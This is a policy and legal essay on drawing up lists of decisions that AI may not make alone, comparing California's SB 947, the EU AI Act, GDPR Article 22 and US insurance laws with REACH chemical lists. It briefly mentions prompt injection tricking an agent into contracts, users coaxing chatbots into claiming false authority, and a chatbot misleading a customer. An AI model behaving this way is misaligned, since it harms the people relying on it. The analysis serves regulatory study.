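# Lists of decisions that AI may not make on its own: how to draw them up and revise them

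## What these lists are, and why chemical lists are a useful comparison

Some laws and company rules name decisions that an artificial intelligence (AI) system may not make without a person. Each of these is a barred decision. An entry is an item on a list of barred decisions, together with its scope, conditions and exemptions (the uses it still permits). California has one of the newest bans. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947 on 30 September 2026, as Xinhua reported in *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). From 1 July 2027, an employer in the state may not "rely solely" on an automated decision system when it disciplines or dismisses an employee. No other US state has such a ban, as Tobey, Carr and Atleson note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026).

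The entry lets employers go on using automated decision systems but restricts how they may rely on them to dismiss people. The enacted text, which CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, defines such a system as any computation built on machine learning, statistics, data analysis or AI whose scores, classifications or recommendations help or replace human judgement about people. Software may track an employee's output, score it and recommend dismissal. But an employer may not dismiss someone on the recommendation alone, and where it is the main ground, a person must corroborate it first. The title of CDF Labor Law's note to employers, *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), is a fair summary. The entry does not cover hiring, pay or promotion.

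### Decisions, tasks and autonomy

Dismissing an employee involves many tasks and one decision. Tasks such as pulling the attendance records, comparing them with the staff handbook and drafting the letter leave the employee's position unchanged, while the decision changes it. A rule about barred decisions lets machines do the tasks but requires a person to make the decision. That line is easy to draw for a dismissal and much harder to draw elsewhere. If software ranks 400 job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top ten, the recruiter makes the hiring decision, but the software has in effect already rejected the other 390.

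An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. It might read the attendance records, write the letter, send it and close the employee's accounts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user. It sets out five levels, from least to most autonomous, and names each after the user's role. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help, a collaborator shares the planning and the work with it, and a consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. The two highest levels are approver and observer. Developers can choose the level separately from the agent's capability, so even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action.

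Barring a decision limits an agent's autonomy at one point without limiting its abilities. The agent may run by itself up to the dismissal, where it must stop for human sign-off, meaning a person's approval of its output before the output takes effect. If the person forms no judgement of their own, the sign-off is only nominal, and whether the law accepts that is a separate question. The "user" in Feng and colleagues' five levels may be another AI agent, so an agent whose every step a second agent approves would rank low on their scale but still fail a rule that requires a person.

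### Three kinds of rule

Lists about AI mix three kinds of rule, and SB 947 contains all three. The first kind bans a use. For example, an employer may not have software infer an employee's protected status, such as religion or disability, even if a manager reviews the inference. The second kind bans deciding without a person. Under SB 947's "solely" rule, the employer may reach the same outcome as long as someone takes part in reaching it. The third kind gives permission with conditions. An employer may rely primarily on software if a person corroborates the result and the employer tells the employee in writing.

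The quickest way to tell these rules apart is to check what changes when a person is involved in the decision. A ban on a use still applies, but a ban on deciding without a person no longer does. Under a permission with conditions, involving a person meets at most one of several requirements.

The best-known lists in AI law belong to the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, and neither is simply a list of decisions reserved for people. The Article 5 list names the practices that the Act prohibits. There are nine in the European Commission's *AI Act*, a public guide to the law:

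- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of the internet or CCTV to build facial recognition databases
- emotion recognition in workplaces and education
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in public places
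- generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material

The first eight took effect in February 2025. The last took effect on 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms.

Nearly all of these are bans on a use. An employer who uses a camera to read staff's emotions breaks Article 5 however carefully a manager weighs the readings, unless the purpose is medical or concerns safety. The explicit consent of the person shown lifts the newest ban, at least for images of adults, according to the wording that Jarovsky quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). Approval by the system's operator does not. The exception is the entry on crime prediction, which covers predictions that rest solely on profiling or personality traits, as the compliance guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices* notes. The Act leaves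 police free to use software in support of a human assessment that already rests on objective facts. The word "solely" has much the same effect here as in California.

Annex III lists "high-risk" uses, which the Act allows only under strict requirements. It groups specific uses under eight broad areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, border control, and justice and democratic processes. Within employment, the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* covers systems for recruiting and for making decisions about the terms of a working relationship, including its termination. So software may decide to dismiss a worker under Annex III if the system's maker and the employer meet requirements on matters such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, whereas California will not let software make that decision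 alone.

Having a human make the final decision also doesn't remove a use from Annex III. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that, under the draft guidelines, a hiring tool that materially influences who gets a job is generally high-risk even when a recruiter makes the final choice. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* explains that human involvement affects the classification only as evidence that the software does narrow procedural or preparatory work, or improves work a person has already finished. The closest EU counterpart to the Californian entry is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing.

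The EU has also made Article 5 harder to change than Annex III. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) sets out how each can change. Only new legislation can alter the prohibitions in Article 5. The Commission can amend Annex III by itself, through a delegated act (a rule it makes under powers given to it by the Parliament and the Council). It may add a use that falls within one of the eight areas and poses a risk at least equal to that of the uses already listed.

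### REACH and its three lists

EU law has restricted dangerous chemicals by list since 1976. REACH (registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals), the EU's main chemicals regulation, has been in force since 2007 and took over the older restrictions in 2009. It uses three lists, which have quite different consequences for the substances on them.

The Candidate List holds "substances of very high concern", such as chemicals that cause cancer, damage fertility, or persist and build up in living things. Substances qualify by hazard, meaning their capacity to do harm, regardless of how much harm they do in actual use. Suppliers must tell business customers, and consumers who ask, when a product contains more than 0.1% of a listed substance by weight. Listing also makes a substance a candidate for stricter treatment, but does not itself ban it.

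That treatment is inclusion on the authorisation list, Annex XIV. Each substance on the list has a "sunset date", after which nobody in the EU may use it, or sell it for use, unless the Commission has authorised the particular use. A company that wants to continue has to apply for authorisation and justify the use.

The restriction list, Annex XVII, has the opposite default: everything stays legal except what an entry limits or forbids. Some entries come close to a total ban, like entry 6 on asbestos, which names six types of fibre. Others are narrow. Since 22 April 2026, for example, clay targets for sport shooting may contain no more than 50 milligrams per kilogram of certain cancer-causing hydrocarbons. In the usual procedure, as the European Commission describes it, a member state, or the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) at the Commission's request, proposes a restriction, arguing that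 existing controls do not manage a risk adequately and that the whole EU needs to act. Risk, unlike hazard, includes how likely the harm is in actual use. The public then comments, one ECHA committee assesses the risk and another the social and economic effects, and the Commission decides together with the member states.

DEHP, a chemical that softens PVC plastic and harms reproduction, has been put on all three lists. EU law already restricted it in toys and childcare articles before REACH, and that rule became part of entry 51 of Annex XVII. DEHP was added to the Candidate List in 2008 and to Annex XIV in 2011, with a sunset date in February 2015. Authorisation governs what people do with a substance inside the EU and does not cover an imported vinyl floor or raincoat that already contains it, whereas restrictions also apply to imports. In August 2014 the Commission closed a proposal to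 restrict DEHP and three related softeners in finished articles without changing the list. ECHA and Denmark tried again in 2016, this time with an assessment that added up people's exposure to all four chemicals from different articles. The revised entry 51 now bars articles in which the four together reach 0.1% by weight of any plasticised material.

DEHP is therefore on three lists at once. One requires sellers to disclose it, one requires users to seek permission, and one keeps it out of specified goods. AI law has no close equivalent to the second, because a company that meets the requirements under Annex III of the AI Act doesn't have to ask the Commission to approve its particular use. Annex XVII, in turn, has only a loose equivalent to a ban on AI deciding without a person. The nearest is perhaps entry 59, on paint strippers containing the solvent dichloromethane, which also makes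 what is lawful depend on who does the job, since it lets member states exempt professionals under certain conditions.

### The case for the comparison

Chemical lists are a useful comparison mainly because the people who draw up either kind of list must name harmful things in general terms, before they know how much harm those things will do and while someone is making money from them.

Regulators face uncertainty with both chemicals and AI. PFAS are a group of more than 10,000 mostly synthetic chemicals. All of them persist in the environment, and some harm people. Regulators have to decide what to do about the group while batteries, semiconductors and medical products depend on some of its members. For its 2026 review of Article 5 and Annex III, the Commission examined 3,791 reported AI incidents, most of them drawn from media coverage, and found the descriptions too brief to support exact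 proportions. AI rules also face commercial resistance. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947, citing compliance costs and potential penalties, while the state's labour federation sponsored it.

Chemical regulation also has a record long enough to include failures, which AI lists do not yet have. The Commission has closed restriction procedures on cadmium in artists' paints, five cobalt salts and, in March 2026, substances in disposable nappies, all without acting. Exemptions have also expired. The last one for new uses of asbestos, which covered certain industrial electrolysis plants, ended in July 2025. Nobody has comparable experience with an entry such as California's, which has not begun to apply.

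Others have drawn this analogy, but with a different part of REACH. A 2020 blog post, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?*, starts from the duty to register chemicals and the principle "no data, no market". As a thought experiment, it proposes that companies register facial recognition systems or driverless cars, along with standard test results. It mentions that some uses of AI might be better banned, but leaves open how to write and revise the list of bans.

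### Where the comparison may fail

A substance's properties don't change. DEHP is the same molecule now as in 2008, and regulators changed their view of it between 2014 and the revised entry because they had a better account of people's exposure to it. AI developers, by contrast, replace their systems within months. An entry based on a weakness of current software, such as a tendency to misread an employee's record, loses its justification once the weakness is gone, and a use that looked harmless when legislators drew up the list may become harmful. For this reason, the AI Act requires the Commission to review both lists every year. The difference between chemicals and AI is smaller where an entry is based on the decision itself, because a dismissal harms the employee equally whichever model recommended it.

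When AI may not make a decision, a person also still has to make it. A toy manufacturer that may not use DEHP can choose another softener or material, or stop making the toy, but an employer still has to decide whether an employee stays. Every entry on a list of barred decisions therefore means more work for people, who have their own biases and error rates. An entry does good only if their involvement improves the outcome in some respect, such as accuracy or having somebody to hold responsible. Chemical regulators face a milder form of this problem when manufacturers switch to a similar substance. Manufacturers often replaced PFOA, a banned PFAS chemical, with the related PFHxA, and in 2024 the Commission had to restrict that too.

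Decisions have no equivalent of a chemical formula. DEHP is C₂₄H₃₈O₄, and a laboratory can measure whether a piece of plastic contains 0.1% of it. ECHA's enforcement forum keeps a list of analytical methods for checking compliance with Annex XVII. An inspector checking whether an employer relied "solely" on software would instead have to reconstruct what a manager read and considered before signing. Decisions are also easy to relabel. A company that may not let software dismiss a worker might let it allocate shifts, and the software might give that worker none.

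## What an entry names, and what follows when it is broken

California's entry on dismissals names a type of decision. Other entries name the purpose of a system, a type of transaction, a sum of money, or how far an AI agent may go before a person steps in. The choice matters because a company that wants to keep its automation will look for a way to describe it that the entry doesn't cover. Chemical regulators have faced the same tactic for decades, and it has shaped how they write their rules.

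### The parts of a chemical entry

Each entry in REACH's Annex XVII identifies a substance in column 1 and sets the conditions in column 2, including the types of product they apply to. HSENI's *REACH Restrictions*, a guide from Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, suggests that importers who don't know which chemicals their goods contain start from column 2. An importer of books, for instance, can probably ignore the entry on azo dyes in fabrics.

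Entry 51, which restricts DEHP and three related softeners, shows how much depends on the wording. It lists the four by chemical name, so a supplier can't avoid the restriction by selling DEHP under a new brand. The 0.1% limit applies to the four combined, so a manufacturer can't use 0.09% of each. The limit is also measured against the plasticised material alone, so a chair with a vinyl seat full of DEHP doesn't pass just because it has a heavy steel frame.

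HSENI explains that Entry 50 limits hydrocarbons both in the oils that go into tyres and in the tyres themselves. If it limited only the oils, a company could make its tyres abroad with oil that exceeds the limit and import them.

A list of barred decisions needs similar protection. The drafters have to describe each decision so that renaming it doesn't exempt it, set limits that two inspectors would measure the same way, and account for companies that split one large act into many small ones.

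### Entries that name a purpose

Annex III of the AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended purpose. A system is high-risk if its provider, the company that puts it on the market, intends it for one of the listed uses. This test is clear enough for software sold to screen CVs, but much less clear for an AI agent sold for general office work. Hacker and Holweg (2026), in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, conclude that such an agent is not high-risk merely because it could screen CVs. Its provider can also exclude high-risk areas in the instructions for use.

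The Act addresses this in Article 25. An employer who puts a general-purpose agent to work on recruitment changes its purpose and legally becomes the provider of a high-risk system. But the employer then owes the authorities information that only the underlying model's developer has, such as details of the data behind the model. Negotiators dropped those developers from the Act's duty to cooperate, and Hacker and Holweg want to put them back. So a purpose entry is hard to escape altogether, but its duties can fall on the party least able to meet them. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) also note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has delayed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

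The prohibitions in Article 5 depend less on what the provider intended. For manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable people and social scoring, Hacker and Holweg think a system is prohibited if it can generally behave in the prohibited way, even if neither its provider nor its user intended this. For emotion recognition at work or crime prediction, the provider breaks the law only by designing the system for that purpose, while the user breaks it by using the system that way. For real-time biometric identification by the police, only use is prohibited. An entry that names a capability is the hardest to avoid, but it also covers a lot. Almost any fluent chatbot could manipulate someone, so on this reading it is hard to say which general-purpose agents a company could safely sell.

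### Entries that name a decision, in one direction

US health insurers often require a doctor to get their approval before treating a patient, a step called prior authorisation. More than a dozen states now have rules on AI in these and similar decisions, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026). The rules usually let software approve a treatment but require a clinician to make the decision before the insurer refuses one.

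An entry may bar software only from refusing treatment, because a wrong refusal deprives the patient of treatment, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, which insurers will protect without a law. Such an entry also saves labour, since clinicians review only the requests that software hasn't approved. But it assumes that approvals are fairly harmless, and patients sometimes undergo operations they didn't need, which other members pay for through their premiums.

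The laws differ in what they bar and when they take effect. The table draws on the bills and two surveys: Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan's *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026).

| Law | Applies from | What software may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 815 | Plans issued or renewed from 1 January 2026 | Make a refusal on medical grounds, wholly or partly |
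| Washington SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | Serve as the only means of denying, delaying or modifying care |
| Iowa HF 2635 | 1 July 2026 | Serve as the sole basis for denying, delaying or downgrading a request |
| Indiana HB 1271 | 1 July 2026 | Serve as the sole basis for paying a claim at a cheaper billing code |
| Georgia SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | Issue a refusal before a review in which a clinician takes part |
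| Illinois SB 3114 | 1 January 2028 | Move a claim to a cheaper code unless a person makes or reviews the change |

California acted earlier, when its governor signed SB 1120 on 28 September 2024, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1120* (2024). Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), AI may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. The better reading is that software may still approve requests, though the drafters could have said so explicitly. The sentence after the ban reserves any "determination of medical necessity" for a licensed clinician, which on its own would seem to rule out automatic approvals too. But it refers back to a provision that reserves only denials and modifications, and under another provision a plan's ordinary staff are expected to approve requests.

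Each extra verb in these laws blocks a way around the ban. If California had barred only denials, an insurer could let software leave a request in a queue until the patient gave up, or approve a cheaper treatment instead. In the Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635*, "downgrade" covers treating an urgent request as a standard one and substituting a lower-level service. Illinois and Indiana address insurers that pay a claim at a lower rate instead of refusing it. Indiana also bars doctors from using AI to submit claims unless they or a billing professional review the claims.

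The wording of one sentence can greatly change what an entry forbids, as a Texas bill shows. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815*, as Senator Schwertner introduced it, barred insurers' reviewers from using an algorithm as the "sole basis" for refusing care. A committee then rewrote it to forbid using software to "suggest, recommend, generate, provide, make, or assist in making" a refusal, which would have kept software out of refusals altogether. The law enacted in 2025 falls between these two versions and says software may not "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination". It is debatable whether software partly makes a refusal when a doctor follows its recommendation.

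The Texan entry at least uses a term that the state's insurance code defines. An adverse determination is a finding that care is not medically necessary or appropriate, or that it is experimental. But such a precise definition leaves gaps. An insurer that refuses a scan because the plan excludes it, or because a form is incomplete, has not made an adverse determination. The law also expressly allows software for administrative support and fraud detection, so an insurer might let software delay a claim as suspicious without formally refusing it.

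Summaries can blur these differences. Becker's describes Georgia's law as a ban on coverage decisions "based solely on AI". The Georgia General Assembly's *S. B. 444* is stricter. Software may "participate in decision-making processes", but may not issue a refusal until a clinician has taken part in a review, and may never override that clinician's judgement.

### Transactions and sums of money

By contrast, the law generally lets machines conclude ordinary contracts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that in Australia, for example, a court cannot treat a contract as invalid solely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. Hacker and Holweg propose a similar rule for the EU, under which an agent's contracts would normally bind the company that deploys it. They would add a statutory list of transactions that agents may not conclude, or may conclude only with stronger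 safeguards. The list could cover the disposal of core assets, structural corporate acts and commitments above a set value, such as €1 million, depending on the sector. Their main worry is that someone might trick an agent into a ruinous contract, for example by hiding instructions in a document it reads, a technique called prompt injection.

German commercial law already sets such limits for people. A business can give someone a general power to act for it (*Prokura*). By statute, the holder may conclude nearly any business contract but may not sell the whole enterprise, and needs special permission to sell its land. Limits that the business sets privately are much weaker. If it tells the holder never to sign for more than €50,000 and the holder signs for €60,000, the contract generally still binds the business. Similar rules protect people who deal with company directors. A supplier can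 therefore rely on a signature without checking the buyer's internal instructions.

Hacker and Holweg would apply both parts of this rule to AI agents. An agent would have no authority to make a listed transaction, and the other party could check the list in advance. For any other transaction, the company's private limits on the agent would affect the other party only if that party knew, or should have known, that the agent was exceeding them.

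To publicize these limits, companies would choose from standard grades of authority and display them as a traffic-light colour for people and as machine-readable certificates for other agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) makes a related proposal for a verifiable chain of authority that lets outsiders check what an agent may do and under what conditions. Such a signal is more reliable than what an agent says in conversation, because a clever user can talk a chatbot into claiming powers it doesn't have.

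The grades would also shift losses, sometimes onto the customer. A tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable after its website chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares. Hacker and Holweg suggest that the chatbot could have signalled that it had authority to sell ordinary tickets but not to grant rebates, and that any promise of a rebate would then have been void. This would have helped the airline but left the customer with much less to rely on. Whether that is fair depends on how many customers would notice and understand a coloured light.

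A sum of money is the clearest unit, provided the contract has a fixed price, but it is also the easiest to get round. An agent that may not sign one contract for €1 million can sign eleven for €95,000 each. Entry 51 addresses this problem by adding the four softeners together, and a list of transactions could add contracts together too. But a supplier who sells one of the eleven batches cannot see the other ten, and would no longer know whether its contract was binding. The law could add up only the contracts between the same two parties, which would protect the supplier but let the agent split its orders among suppliers. The problem with "core assets" is that a customer database may be a core asset for one company and a trivial one for another, and outsiders often can't tell which.

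### Counting an agent's steps

Each of these entries names a single act. Osogami, a researcher at IBM, argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) that this isn't enough for advanced agents. He is concerned with human extinction and irreversible catastrophe, but his reasoning applies to smaller harms too. An agent's designers can leave out actions that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon, but they can't foresee where thousands of harmless actions will lead when the agent has chosen each one to serve a goal. CERNAI (2026) makes much the same criticism of safety measures that filter a model's inputs and outputs, because the harm from an agent comes from its behaviour over time and not from any one output.

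Osogami would therefore limit how many actions an agent may take in a row before a person steps in. In his simplest version, regulators may raise the limit by one action once there is enough evidence that every sequence at the current limit carries very low risk. For example, they may allow 50 actions in a row based on evidence about sequences of 49. Developers or deployers would give a regulator a list of the actions open to the agent, the limit and how they measure it, and the evidence from shorter sequences. When several agents work together, the limit would apply to the whole network of their actions.

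The word "every" is hard to justify with evidence. An agent with 20 possible actions can perform 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different sequences of five actions, so tests can cover only a sample. Osogami accepts that a sequence's length does not directly measure its risk, but argues that longer sequences let an agent achieve more, including more harm.

A limit of 50 actions, unlike a limit of €1 million, requires someone to decide first what counts as one action. Osogami suggests counting only actions with tangible effects outside the agent, such as calls to other software, and ignoring its internal reasoning. Developers would define the actions themselves, which he expects would make them spell out everything the agent may do. It would also give them a reason to bundle ten operations into one software call and count it once. He has no solution for separate agents whose actions combine by chance.

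A limit on steps also can't replace a list of decisions. An agent limited to 50 steps could dismiss an employee at step three. Osogami's own scheme requires someone to exclude actions that are dangerous on their own before the counting starts.

### A hiring agent that rejects nobody

Suppose the employer in the earlier case, with 400 job applicants, lets an AI agent fill its ten interview slots. The agent scores the applications, sets the cut-off so that ten people clear it, ranks them and books their interviews. It sends no rejections, so the other 390 applicants never hear back. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists screening CVs, ranking candidates and scheduling interviews among the normal actions of recruitment agents.

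An entry that forbids AI to "reject an applicant" would probably not cover this agent, since it never sends or records a rejection. A one-directional entry like those in health insurance, which let software approve a request but not refuse one, would do no better. An insurer can approve one patient's scan without refusing anyone else's, but once the agent has given ten people the ten slots, it has shut out everybody else. One-directional entries protect people only where approvals are not scarce.

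Annex III does apply to the agent, because it covers recruitment as a purpose, whatever the individual steps. Nannini and colleagues classify such agents as high-risk and also point to Article 22 of the GDPR. If the employer has adapted a general office agent, Article 25 makes the employer the agent's provider. But high-risk status doesn't stop the agent from choosing the ten.

Hacker and Holweg's list would not cover it either, because an invitation to an interview does not dispose of an asset and commits the employer to almost nothing. Adding employment contracts to the list would involve a person only when the employer makes an offer, long after the agent has excluded the 390.

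More oddly, a limit of five autonomous steps would stop the agent halfway through its ten calendar bookings, because each booking is an action with outside effects. The recruiter would then look at five bookings and decide whether to allow more. Nothing would direct the recruiter's attention to the people left out, because the agent scored them internally and leaving someone out is not an action.

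The entry that works best here names the effect on the applicant, for example by providing that no AI system may determine which applicants a person will not consider. The cut-off, the ranking and the allocation of slots all have that effect, so splitting the decision among them doesn't avoid the ban. This wording is broad enough that it would also stop a hospital's software from removing applicants who lack a nursing licence, so the hospital would need an exemption. The drafters could also follow the tyre entry and control two stages, requiring a person to set the cut-off and to approve the list of applicants who fall below it.

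### Fines, void contracts and reversed decisions

An entry that describes the right thing may still achieve little if breaking it has the wrong consequence. The most familiar consequence is a fine, which for breaches of Article 5 of the AI Act can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In California, the official who supervises health plans may impose a penalty for each failure to meet the requirements of SB 1120, and a wilful violation of the wider health plan act is a crime. Chemical inspectors usually go further. According to HSENI, a breach of Annex XVII will almost always lead them to prohibit the activity, and authorities have successfully prosecuted a number of companies.

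Fines suit harms that are too small or too scattered for anyone to take to court. But regulators can only fine violations they detect, which is why Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's use of automated systems at any time. There must also be someone to pay the fine. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes "orphan" agents whose deployer has dissolved, died or never existed as a legal person, and considers making registration a condition of doing business. Fines also don't help a patient whose insurer wrongly refused treatment.

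A rule that makes the contract invalid, by contrast, can be enforced without an inspector. If an agent signs away a listed asset, the company can refuse to perform and defend itself in court on that ground. But this protects the company that deployed the agent, which is also the party that broke the rule, while the other party loses the deal. German law generally lets a business approve a contract afterwards if its representative lacked authority. If the same applied to AI agents, a company could keep the contracts that turned out well and reject the rest, unless the law let the other party withdraw before the company approved the contract. Invalidity therefore works best for one-off transactions so large that the other party can be expected to check the list first.

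For a patient, an employee or an applicant, the most useful remedy is usually a new decision. The Texas law requires a notice of refusal to give the clinical basis and explain how to appeal to an independent review organisation, but it does not void a refusal merely because software made it. A patient who appeals can win by showing that the treatment was necessary, but proof that no doctor looked at the request wouldn't by itself reverse the refusal. In California, a plan that refuses a doctor's request must give the name and direct telephone number of the health professional responsible, which makes it easier to find out whether a doctor looked at the request.

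Reversal also has to come in time. An insurer can still approve a scan a month late, but the delay may already have done harm. An employer who has already filled the job can't give the 390 applicants a fresh chance without taking the post from someone who did nothing wrong. The only options left by then are a fine or perhaps compensation, so an entry on hiring has to require a person's involvement before the interviews begin.

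## How much human involvement takes a decision off the list

An entry that forbids AI to decide alone needs a test for whether a person took part in the decision. If the test is weak, the employer with 400 applicants can leave its agent unchanged and have a recruiter click "approve" under the list of ten. Lawmakers in the EU and California have tried several tests, which differ mainly in what the person must do and who has to prove it.

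### "Solely" in EU data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can insist on human intervention and contest the decision.

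Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities finalised in February 2018, a decision is still "solely" automated if the only human involvement is an employee's click. Human involvement counts only if it is more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. If a bank clerk routinely passes on the computer's refusals, Article 22 still covers those refusals.

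The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks. After a bank refused an applicant a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score and received only general information. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, because the bank could truthfully say it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, while SCHUFA could truthfully say it hadn't refused the loan.

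The judgment focuses on how far the software's output settles the result rather than on who signs. On that reasoning, the ranking of the 400 applicants is the decision, because the recruiter never looks below the tenth name. But the Court did not say how much reliance counts as "strongly". The case also involved two separate companies, and an employer that scores its own staff could argue that no such gap exists, since the employee can put every question to the employer.

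In November 2025, the Commission proposed a change to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. The proposal keeps the word "solely" but widens an exception. A company could treat full automation as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made the decision.

The change has met resistance from member states. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) is dated 20 February. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the apparent removal of the Article 22 change from the Council's draft. Member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October, according to netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026). noyb's *Ranking* analyses more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy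 rules from members of the European Parliament. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a final text, so the original Article 22 remains in force.

### Two people for one match

Article 14(5) of the AI Act specifies who must check the results of remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in CCTV footage with a watch list. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people "with the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate, which could exempt many of the most likely users. Like the Act's other obligations for high-risk systems, the rule doesn't apply yet.

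A second person helps only if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm the same false match 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If the same blurred images fool both, the figure stays close to 10%. Article 14(5) requires them to verify separately but lets both see the software's answer first, so one wrong suggestion can mislead them both. According to one of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, it may be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically, though such a log can't prove that either person looked at the images.

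The rule suits face recognition because the checkers can compare two pictures. A manager reviewing a recommended dismissal has only the recommendation, unless the law specifies what to compare it with.

### California's two attempts

California's legislature first tried to do this in 2025 with SB 7, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney. The text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline, dismiss or "deactivate" workers (deactivation usually means locking a gig worker out of an app). If an employer relied mainly on software for such a decision, a human reviewer had to examine the software's output and gather any other relevant information. Employers also had to warn workers at least 30 days before introducing a system that would affect them, and could not base decisions about them only or mainly on customer ratings.

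Governor Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, reproduced in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), he criticised "unfocused notification requirements" that he said would apply to even the most innocuous tools. He also thought customer ratings could help employers reward good staff. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him for stopping a "sweeping approach".

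McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 947 (Crowell & Moring, *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")*, 2026). The new bill did not ban customer ratings or require notice before use. Early versions allowed workers to sue for damages, but legislators removed that provision, as the successive digests on CalMatters show. They weakened the bill again between a committee hearing in June and the final votes at the end of August.

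| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Notice before the employer uses software | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer's duty if software is the main ground | Review the output and any other relevant information | Investigate independently | Corroborate the decision with the software's own data or other information |
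| What the worker can ask for | A copy of 12 months of data | A copy of 12 months of data | A description of the data |

The change to the reviewer's duty matters most. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), the reviewer may check the decision against the same data the software used. The statute also mentions personnel files, managers' evaluations, peer reviews and witness interviews, but only as alternatives. Suppose software recommends dismissing a warehouse worker for 90 idle minutes. The reviewer may check only the log the software used. That would reveal a counting error, but not that the worker stopped because a scanner broke or a colleague needed first aid.

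Under another provision, the employer may not use the output to discipline or dismiss the employee if the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. But the statute doesn't require the reviewer to have any training, a minimum amount of time or independence from the manager who wants the dismissal.

Much also depends on the words "solely" and "primarily", which the statute does not define. If the software was only one ground among several, the employer needs neither corroboration nor a notice, so it has a reason to call the software a minor factor. To counter this, the law shifts the burden of proof. Once the authorities show that the employer used software to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. The condition for this shift mentions a "disciplinary or deactivation decision"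 but not a dismissal. The phrase appears to be left over from an earlier draft, and an employer's lawyer may well try to exploit it.

The employee first learns about the software from a notice that comes with the decision. The notice must disclose that the employer relied primarily on software and that a person reviewed and corroborated the result. It must also name a contact and tell the employee about the ban on retaliation. An employer who wrongly treats the software as a minor factor sends no notice, and the employee may never find out that there was anything to complain about. SB 7 required notice before the software was used, which would have reduced this problem.

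Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. Only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, though they may also seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees in court. "Workers can't sue," the law professor Robin Feldman told the Guardian, according to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). The small penalty therefore matters more than it would if unfairly dismissed employees could claim damages under the law.

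Unions and their allies argued that unchecked software pushes people to work at unsafe speeds and punishes them for mistakes they didn't make. They cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder in which 60% of managers used AI for decisions such as raises and dismissals, and a fifth of those let it make final decisions without human input. ResumeBuilder, which helps people write CVs, is not an ideal source for this, and the survey doesn't show how many people software has dismissed. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) "declared victory" when Newsom signed the bill. But in their letter to the committee, supporters had praised the bill's requirement of "independent corroboration", which the signed text no longer clearly contains.

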